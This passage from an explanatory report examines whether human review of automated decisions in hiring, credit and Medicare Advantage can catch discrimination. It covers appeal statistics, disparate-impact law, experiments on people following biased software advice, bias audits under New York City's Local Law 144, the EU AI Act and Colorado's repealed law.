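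The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted detailed guidance on the new articles. Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the articles apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and in which no human had a meaningful part. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The firm points out that many decisions regarded as automated involve a human at some stage. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

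This inconsistency can leave people without any review. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the ICO examined recruitment tools and found that many employers called them decision support, although there was often no meaningful human involvement. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions has no reason to tell applicants that software did, or to offer them human review. According to the legal directory Chambers and Partners, employers can either admit that they automate decisions and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that people really take part. An employer that does neither breaks the law, but the rejected applicant is unlikely to find out.

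### Denials that nobody appeals

Even people who receive a formal refusal and can appeal rarely do. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. These plans often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, a requirement known as prior authorisation. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that members or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials issued in 2024, and that the plans partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

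At those rates, 1,000 denials lead to 115 appeals and about 93 reversals. The plans uphold the other 22 denials on appeal, and nobody re-examines the 885 that are not appealed. Review seems to work well for those who reach it. Federal rules require a plan that upholds a denial to send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask, but this too helps only people who appealed. If some groups appeal less often, they will also benefit less.

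The reversal rate of about 80% can't be applied to the 885 denials that weren't appealed, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to help with an appeal if the case is strong. Appeals also bring in new documents, so a plan can reverse a denial that was correct on the file it had at the time. On the other hand, some patients with excellent cases are too ill or too confused by the letter to appeal. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, the number of wrong denials could be anything from 93, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 978, if they were all wrong.

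Examining a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed, narrows this range. The inspector general of the US health department did so in a 2022 report on 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In a sample of prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 130 of the 1,000 denials would be wrong, far fewer than the appeals suggest. Even if all 93 reversals were among them, 37 wrong denials would remain uncorrected. If most reversals depended on new documents, the number left uncorrected would be closer to 130.

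If that range held for the about 4.1 million denials that plans across the programme issued in 2024, roughly 150,000 to 530,000 requests that met the rules would have stayed refused. This estimate is rough because it applies an error rate from 2019 to denials from 2024, and the insurers may have become better or worse in between.

These figures provide little information about AI because plans report how many requests they deny and how many denials they reverse, but do not separate denials that software recommended from those that a nurse or doctor reached unaided. Automation seems to matter in some areas. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. But the subcommittee's figures do not show how much of the rise the software caused.

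The lawsuit that patients filed against UnitedHealth in 2023 shows the problem with reversal rates. It alleges that the company's algorithm has an error rate of over 90%, on the ground that more than 90% of the denials that patients challenged were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the alleged error rate is based on about two in every thousand denials, and those were challenged by the patients most willing to appeal. The low appeal rate is more troubling for a right to review on request, because it would mean that the right reached almost nobody.

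### What people must know in order to ask

Some people don't ask for review because they don't know they can. PPC Land reports that in a survey the AP published in April 2026, close to 40% of people in the Netherlands didn't know they could ask for a human to step in when software makes decisions about them. The GDPR had by then applied for eight years, so time alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

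A rejection email could give an applicant most of what she needs to seek review. It would need to tell her that software made the decision, that she can have a person look at it, and when she should reply by. To write a useful reply, she also needs the reasons for the decision and the data behind them. "Your profile was not a good match" gives her nothing specific to respond to. If the email says that the software recorded a 24-month gap and that she would have scored 63 with a two-month gap, she can correct the entry or, if it is right, explain the gap.

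The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to requiring this in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result and spent years trying to get a proper answer. The Court linked her right to an explanation to the rights in Article 22, reasoning that people cannot effectively give their view of a decision or contest it if they don't understand it.

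The Court also said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be an adequate explanation, because the woman could not easily understand either. The agency could instead tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. For the applicant with the 54, the sentence about the two-month gap does this. The ruling's one weakness for people in her position is that it interprets a right of access, so they have to ask for the explanation before they can decide whether to ask for a review.

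American credit law puts more of the burden on the company. Since the 1970s, a lender that refuses credit has had to tell the applicant the specific reasons or that they have a right to request them, whether or not the applicant suspects that anything went wrong. The fine on Uber also covered the information it gave drivers. According to press reports that Kaamel cites, the AP considered the reasons for deactivations not detailed enough for drivers to understand and challenge them.

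To contest a decision, a person needs more than a clear explanation of it. The applicant may learn exactly how many points she lost for the gap but not know whether a letter from a former manager or proof of a recent course would persuade a recruiter to disregard it. Some applicants will tailor their letters if they know what would persuade a recruiter, and employers may worry about this. But a reviewer can check a course certificate, and taking a course because the employer values it is hardly cheating.

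Finally, a rejected job applicant needs an answer while it can still help her. Colorado's adopted rules would allow 45 days for a review. The GDPR gives a company one month to report what it has done about a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. Both periods are longer than the two weeks for platform workers, and neither law requires the employer to keep the job open. An employer could still invite her to an interview if it sent its rejections two weeks before making an offer and reviewed the replies in between.

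## Why review of single cases can miss discrimination

Suppose the applicant's review succeeds and she gets her interview. The software still deducts points from everyone else with a gap, most of them women, so the disadvantage for women remains almost unchanged.

### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Software that took ten points off every woman's score would do this. Disparate impact is a markedly worse outcome for a protected group under a rule that looks neutral. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude many more women than men even if nobody intended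 it. The penalty for gaps could have the same effect.

A neutral rule with an unequal effect can still be lawful. EU law, where the related concept is indirect discrimination, accepts such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. American employment law uses a three-step test, which Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* sets out. The person suing must show that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that works equally well with a less unequal effect. In either system, the employer would have to explain what a two-year gap indicates about how well someone will do this job.

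EU directives forbid both kinds of discrimination in employment on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covers both, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the part on disparate impact. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 not to enforce laws against policies whose discriminatory effects are often unintended. According to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025, reasoning that intentional discrimination is worse. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*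 reports that the agency's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat objected, citing the growing use of AI tools with biases of their own.

The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on selecting employees adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In its view, unequal results should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest that the employer meant to discriminate. The opinion does not change the statute. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and under state and local laws, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White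 House, for review, a proposal to withdraw its guidelines. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate-impact case on its way to the Supreme Court may also affect employment law.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that until Congress passes new laws, traditional civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for what their automated systems do. The EEOC no longer looks for disparate impact, so finding it falls largely to states and to rejected applicants, and each applicant knows about only one rejection. Employers still have a reason to keep statistics on disparate impact, because the law firm Ogletree Deakins expects the same numbers to be used as evidence of intentional discrimination.

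### The argument that review is not enough

Someone who thinks that review after the fact cannot deal with disparate impact could argue as follows:

1. Disparate impact becomes visible only when somebody compares the results of many people.
2. A reviewer looks at one person's file.
3. Most of the people affected do not know about the pattern, and few of them ask for a review.
4. Reviewers may share the software's bias or follow it.
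5. A successful review changes one result and leaves the rule behind it in place.

The argument needs only some of the five claims. If few people ask for review, and each success helps only the person who asked, review cannot remove the disadvantage even when every reviewer is perceptive and fair. The other claims explain why a reviewer is unlikely to notice the problem and take it to somebody who could change the rule.

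### What one file can reveal

A reviewer can sometimes find discrimination in a single file. If the software uses sex as an input, the reviewer can change "female" to "male", run the application again and see whether the score goes up. A higher score would be good evidence of direct discrimination, and the reviewer would not need to compare outcomes across many applicants.

Some neutral rules are also suspicious on their face. In *O'Flynn v Adjudication Officer* (1996), the Court of Justice considered a British payment towards funeral costs that covered only funerals held in the United Kingdom. The Court did not require proof that the rule in practice affected a much higher proportion of migrant workers, only that it was liable to do so. A recruiter who knows that the software penalises career gaps could reason in the same way, since it is common knowledge that more women than men interrupt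 their careers to look after children. Colorado's act would help, because it entitles the reviewer to know the main factors behind an output.

This is the best objection to the claim that disparate impact shows only in a comparison. It works for rules that a person can state in a sentence, but much of what a trained model does is harder to state. Goodman, in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, describes a tool that predicts which applicants will have good attendance. Its makers can stop it from using illness or pregnancy directly, but in a large dataset it will probably find proxies for them, and the employer may be unable to tell which ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, gives an example where the harm begins with the definition of a good employee. If a company trains its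 software to find people who are rarely late, and people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work because they are poorer, the software will mark them down even if they do the job better. A reviewer who opens one of these applicants' files will see a long commute, which looks like an ordinary business reason.

A reviewer also cannot tell from one file how large the effect is. The software might deduct points for gaps and add points for voluntary work, which could help many of the same women. Whether women lose out overall, and by how much, depends on the sum of many such adjustments. A recruiter who spots the penalty for gaps has reason to suspect discrimination, but would still need to compare outcomes for men and women across many applications.

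### Who knows about the pattern

People usually cannot tell whether a system discriminated against them because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, they cannot see why it decided as it did. Even a full explanation of one decision leaves out what happened to everyone else. In 2006, a German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, without an interview. She suspected discrimination and asked whether the company had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that EU law gave her no right to that information, although a company's refusal to disclose anything could count as one fact pointing towards discrimination. The Court's later ruling on credit scores would help someone like her learn how software had used her own data, but it does not entitle her to other applicants' results.

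People can ask for a review without knowing about a pattern, as the applicant did because she thought the employer had misjudged her. But people who lose out under a neutral rule often think the rule is fair. A woman who reads that she lost points for two years away from work may agree that this puts her behind other candidates, and never ask for a review. She might feel differently if she knew that the same rule had removed hundreds of mothers and very few fathers.

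A union or campaign group can sometimes connect individual cases by collecting complaints, as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did for the French Uber drivers, but that effort took six years to produce a fine. A group can also organise only those people who know that something happened to them. Goodman notes that people usually get involved at some stage with applicants who move forward but rarely look at those the software rejects.

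### Two groups of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software selects 300 men and 200 women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 20% ÷ 30%, or 0.67. As a rule of thumb, the EEOC's guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but 0.8 is not a legal limit.

The software has rejected 700 men and 800 women. If 5% of each group ask for a review, 35 men and 40 women will do so. If a fifth of each group's reviews succeed, 7 more men and 8 more women will be accepted.

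| After the software's decision | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 5% ask, and a fifth of them succeed | 307 | 208 | 0.68 |
| The same, but women are half as likely to ask | 307 | 204 | 0.66 |
| The same as the second row, but all 40 women who ask succeed | 307 | 240 | 0.78 |
| A person reviews every rejection and reverses a fifth | 440 | 360 | 0.82 |

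Review on request barely changes the ratio, and lowers it slightly if women ask less often than men. The fourth row shows a deliberately extreme case, in which reviewers grant every request from a woman and only one in five from a man. That could itself be direct discrimination against men, and the ratio is still below 0.8.

The number that matters is the share of all rejected applicants who both ask and win. Call it *x*, and assume that it is the same for men and women. The ratio after review is then

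(0.2 + 0.8*x*) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*x*),

which reaches 0.8 only when *x* is one in six. With a success rate of one in five, five out of every six rejected applicants would have to ask. Better notices and simpler forms could raise the 5% a good deal, but probably not to 83%. Members of private Medicare plans, who stand to lose medical treatment, appeal only about one denial in nine.

Reviewing everyone does much better. The reviewers in the last row treat men and women identically, so the ratio rises only because there were more women to review. The employer also has to offer 300 more interviews. If the number of interviews is fixed, each reversal takes a place from somebody else, and the effect on the ratio depends on whose place it is.

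Changing the rule takes less effort because nobody has to write a letter. Suppose that removing the penalty for gaps lets in 60 more women and 10 more men. The employer then selects 260 women and 310 men, a ratio of 0.84.

Successful reviews sometimes show an employer that its rule needs changing, which is the strongest objection to the claim that a reversal leaves the rule in place. A recruiter who reads three letters about childcare in a month may well mention it to the manager who sets the scoring. But the requests in the second row give little warning. Men and women ask for review at the same rate and succeed at the same rate, 7 out of 35 and 8 out of 40, so an employer that compared its appeals by sex would find no difference. The imbalance is among the 2,000 original decisions, most of which no reviewer has seen. Only the reasons in the letters could reveal it, and when eight successful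 letters are spread over a year and several recruiters, it is easy to treat them as unrelated cases.

### People advised by a biased system

Reviewers could still offset some of the harm if they recognised and resisted unfair results. Three recent studies measured how people choose candidates when they get advice from a biased system.

The largest test on professionals is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained software to predict who would do well. One version ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In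 the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one person from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly gave them advice from the fair version, advice from the discriminatory version or no advice, and paid them according to how well one of their choices had performed.

The professionals followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without advice, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. The fair version removed that preference. The discriminatory version put both women and Italians at a disadvantage. The fair version did not reduce bias based on nationality.

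Even when the software clearly graded one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and their own preferences about gender and nationality mattered as much with the software as without it. The software's influence was weak, but it was enough to change which sex was disadvantaged. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

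The influence was much stronger in an American experiment on race. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. The 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants who did not choose him therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

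Participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no advice or balanced advice. For well-paid jobs, advice with a bias similar to that of real language models favoured white candidates 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. When the advice favoured every white candidate and no others, participants chose white candidates 90% of the time, and when it favoured only non-white candidates, participants chose non-white candidates about as often. In some conditions, even participants who thought the advice was poor shifted their choices towards it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make participants up to 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

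This experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would follow biased advice. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and the candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by taking the advice. But the experiment also shows that people can follow biased advice even when the pattern is visible. Participants saw the candidates side by side, with the machine recommending only one race, and still followed its recommendations.

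The third study found that people helped. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Software showed the portal's recruiters 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could look through the list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list altogether. The researchers divided the rate at which women in the database were chosen by the rate for men:

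| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.85 |
| – of these, candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, candidates they found by searching | 0.88 |

The ratio also rose with the attention recruiters gave candidates. Among recruiters who used the list, it was 0.73 for candidates they glanced at, 0.78 for those they clicked on and 0.85 for those they contacted. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so they had no easy way to add women simply to even up the numbers.

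Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to how hard a vacancy looked, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the vacancies rather than the software. The study counts whom recruiters contacted, and Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired. Even with the best combination, recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men. The mix of vacancies may explain part of the gap, because the ratios compare women and men across the whole database, whatever their trade, and a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower them without any bias. It cannot explain all of it, because recruiters contacted women at a lower rate in about 85% of the 87 job categories.

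Like the earlier studies of overrides, these three tested advice given before a decision, not appeals. In an appeal, a letter can explain that a two-year gap was spent caring for a child, so the 90% figure does not carry over to reviews. Two findings do: showing a person a biased output does not reliably cancel the bias, and a warning may not help. If reviewers lean towards the software's view and grant women's requests half as often as men's, the result is the same as if half as many women had asked, and the ratio drops to 0.66. The Danish figures suggest a remedy, since recruiters did best when they could search beyond the software's list. A fresh review gives the reviewer similar freedom, unlike a review that defers to the software.

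### Where discretion narrowed the gap

The best evidence for human judgement comes from child protection. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that scores each family from 1 to 20 when they decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff often resisted the wrong ones. When the tool gave a family a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.

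De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff may have benefited from having learned the job before the tool existed, as well as from having records they could check. Both advantages help a reviewer catch an error in one file, but they help less against a disparity between groups. The same study found that introducing the tool did not significantly change the disparities examined.

A later study of the county did find that workers reduced a racial gap. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, recalculated their figures with better data from the county. If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children in the cases where staff had a choice, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%,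 a gap of 7.1 points. The ratio between the two rates also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16, so the smaller gap is not just a result of fewer investigations.

This is a counterexample to the claim that people merely follow a biased system, but it is weaker evidence that human review cures discrimination. Before the county introduced the tool, workers had investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Their discretion mostly prevented the tool from adding a new disparity and left the old one nearly unchanged. The comparison with the tool alone is also hypothetical, because the county never let it decide. The new data reversed one of the original findings, that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers, so the researchers no longer say which was better.

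Newer and stronger evidence supports the same conclusion. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together*, 2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score for some families and not for others. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Workers with the score also investigated fewer of the Black children it rated low risk, with no detectable increase in harm to those children. The researchers estimate that workers with the score did better than the software would have done alone, on both effectiveness and equity. However, Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and the comparison with software alone rests on modelling because the software did not decide by itself for any group of families.

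In all of these child-protection studies, a person considered every case before the agency acted, so nobody had to find out about the score, suspect it and write a letter to get a review. The workers also dealt with many families, and in the trial they discussed them in a group, which improved equity more when the team was larger. The studies therefore support giving people a real part in the first decision, but they are much weaker evidence for a review that only one rejected person in twenty requests.

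In *Viés algorítmico e discriminação*, a law thesis at Brazil's Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, Carvalho (2020) argued that human review of automated decisions was perhaps the best tool available at the time against algorithmic discrimination. Brazil had just dropped its requirement that a natural person carry out reviews, and according to Carvalho it had no public policy aimed specifically at the problem. Review could be the best tool available and still be insufficient. Carvalho's view is most convincing where nobody measures results by group, because a reviewer then has at least a small chance of hearing the same complaint often enough to become suspicious. Where somebody does measure them, correcting the decision rule can help more people than review. In the example of the 2,000 applicants, removing the penalty for gaps helped more women than granting all 40 of their requests.

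## What bias audits can and cannot do

In a bias audit, an auditor compares a system's results across groups, either before the employer starts using the system or at intervals during use. A recruiter who reads a few letters a month may never notice how many women the penalty for career gaps excludes. The auditor examines all 2,000 decisions and can find the pattern even if no applicant complains.

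### How an audit works

In the example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the software selected 300 men and 200 women. An auditor would take these steps:

1. Choose the decision. The software's cut, the recruiters' invitations and the final job offers can each give a different ratio. Here the auditor tests the software's cut at 60, where most applicants drop out.
2. Choose the groups. A comparison of men with women can miss a problem that affects only Black women, so a careful auditor also tests combinations of sex and race.
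3. Find out who belongs to which group. Employers can ask applicants to fill in a voluntary form. If many leave it blank, the auditor can guess from names and addresses, but some guesses will be wrong.
4. Compute the selection rates and impact ratios, which here are 30% for men, 20% for women and a ratio of 0.67.
5. Test whether chance could explain the difference.
6. Look for the cause. The auditor can remove one input at a time, score everyone again and see which removal narrows the gap most. If it is the career gap, the employer has to justify the penalty or drop it.
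7. Change the system and test it again, preferably on new applicants.

For the fifth step, a common method divides the difference between the two selection rates by the amount that luck would typically produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *p* is the rate for everyone together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. If the software treated both groups alike, *z* would be above 2 or below −2 only about one time in twenty. For the 2,000 applicants, *z* is 5.2, which would happen by chance less than once in a million audits. If 20 men and 20 women had applied and the software had selected 6 men and 4 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.67, but *z* would be only 0.7 and the auditor could conclude very little.

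Removing the penalty for gaps raised the numbers to 310 men and 260 women, a ratio of 0.84. An auditor who only wanted to get past 0.8 would stop there, but there may well be a second cause, because *z* is still 2.5 and chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one audit in 75. An American employer cannot remove the remaining difference by adding points to women's scores, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting test scores by sex or race.

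### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC's warning level of 0.8 is known as the four-fifths rule. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, New York City's rules will still include the impact ratio.

The rule is popular because anyone with two percentages can apply it. It is unreliable for small groups, as one of the city's worked examples shows. In that example, software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

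With large groups, the rule can miss a real difference. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the software selects 50% of the men and 47% of the women, the ratio is 0.94, which easily passes. But the software selects 300 fewer women than men, and *z* is 4.2.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a ride-hailing platform closes the accounts of 2% of its white drivers and 8% of its Black drivers. Black drivers lose their accounts at four times the rate of white drivers, but if the auditor compares the shares who keep their accounts, 92% and 98%, the ratio is again 0.94.

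A ratio cannot show whether a rule is justified. Requiring a lorry licence for a job driving lorries might produce a ratio of 0.5 and still be lawful, while a pointless question on a form might produce a ratio of 0.9.

### Why one audit before launch is not enough

Before launch, the auditor has no decisions by this employer to examine and has to use other employers' applicants or invented ones. The results can change once people apply to this employer. Suppose that 450 men and 420 women score above 50, but only 300 men and 200 women score above 60. A vendor that tested its software with a cut-off of 50 would report a ratio of 0.93, but an employer that set the cut-off at 60 would get 0.67.

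The ratio can also change while the cut-off stays the same. A recruitment campaign might attract more parents returning to work, or the vendor might update the software. Software that learns from recruiters' choices can also pick up a new preference after the audit. An employer that recalculates its ratios after each change will find such problems sooner than one that waits for a yearly audit, although a small employer would need several months of applicants for the figures to mean much.

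### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law has applied in practice since July 2023.

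Auditors must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not have to test for statistical significance or look for the cause of any disparity. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to change anything. An employer whose software selects women at a third of the rate for men may post that figure and keep using the software, though the figure could help someone suing it for discrimination.

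When software scores applicants, the city's formula can hide the problem entirely. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, regardless of the employer's cut-off. If the median is 45, and 500 of the men and 500 of the women score above it, the published ratio is 1.0. At the employer's actual cut-off of 60, the ratio is still 0.67.

The law also does not give rejected applicants a right to human review. Candidates may request an alternative selection process, but employers need not provide one unless another law requires it, such as when a candidate has a disability.

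That last point comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the first large check on whether employers were obeying the law. In the study, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use identical software, one can avoid the audit by giving the score slightly less weight than the interview. As with the word "solely" in the GDPR, the protection depends on how the employer uses the score, which applicants cannot see. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation,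 in which a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer obeyed the law.

Some employers may have commissioned audits and kept them private. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers thought companies were more likely to post favourable audits, because an unfavourable one could lead to lawsuits and lawyers might advise that breaking the audit law was less risky. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fines, which by the researchers' calculation would total at most $547,500 for a tool used unlawfully every day for a year.

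Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the recruiters who replaced the tools were, and no law requires employers to publish recruiters' selection rates.

### Who enforces the audits

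The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law mainly by waiting for complaints. This defeats much of the purpose of an audit, which is to find problems that applicants cannot see. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who examines the work of public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main findings. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

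Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. But it declined to look for violations nobody had complained about, to research why so few people complain, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found.

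In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described ten months of more aggressive enforcement by the department under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department now has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's early priorities also include prices and subscriptions, so the department must divide its attention between these and hiring software. A 2026 city law, reproduced on the legislation site intro.nyc, requires a study of how such tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees.

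### Data and rights under the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not require anyone to calculate an impact ratio. A vendor of recruitment software might discover, for example, that its records of successful employees include hardly anyone who ever took a career break, and could correct the problem before the software scored any applicants. But the vendor cannot foresee what cut-off every employer will set or who will apply, and software trained on balanced data can still produce unequal results.

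Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR classes as sensitive and restricts. The AI Act therefore lets providers use sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Among other conditions, they must tightly limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. The GDPR does not class sex as sensitive data, so testing for sex bias is legally easier.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do. They must also explain who will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a national authority.

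This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so the company that gave the applicant a 54 would not have to assess its software. A bank would have to assess its lending software, but it could write that the software "may disadvantage women" without measuring whether it does. The two articles, like the act's rules on oversight, will not apply to hiring or lending software before December 2027.

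### Colorado's 2024 law and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to look for discrimination and act on it. K&L Gates' *Navigating the AI Employment Landscape in 2026* (2026) explains that employers using high-risk AI would have had to assess its risks, tell candidates when it influenced a decision, and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They would have had to repeat the impact assessment every year and after any substantial change. If the employer in the example had found the penalty for gaps and left it in place without a good reason, it could have broken the law even if nobody had asked for a review.

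The case for such a duty is that the employer chose the software, holds the data and can change the rule. Critics mostly objected to its cost and complexity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis warned when he signed the law that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he soon set up a working group to revise it.

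On 9 April 2026 the AI company xAI sued in federal court to block Colorado's law, arguing that designing an AI model is protected speech and that the law's duties on discrimination would force it to redesign its product to reflect the state's views on fairness. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that xAI also relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and its limits on state interference with commerce. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law. Three days later the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general.

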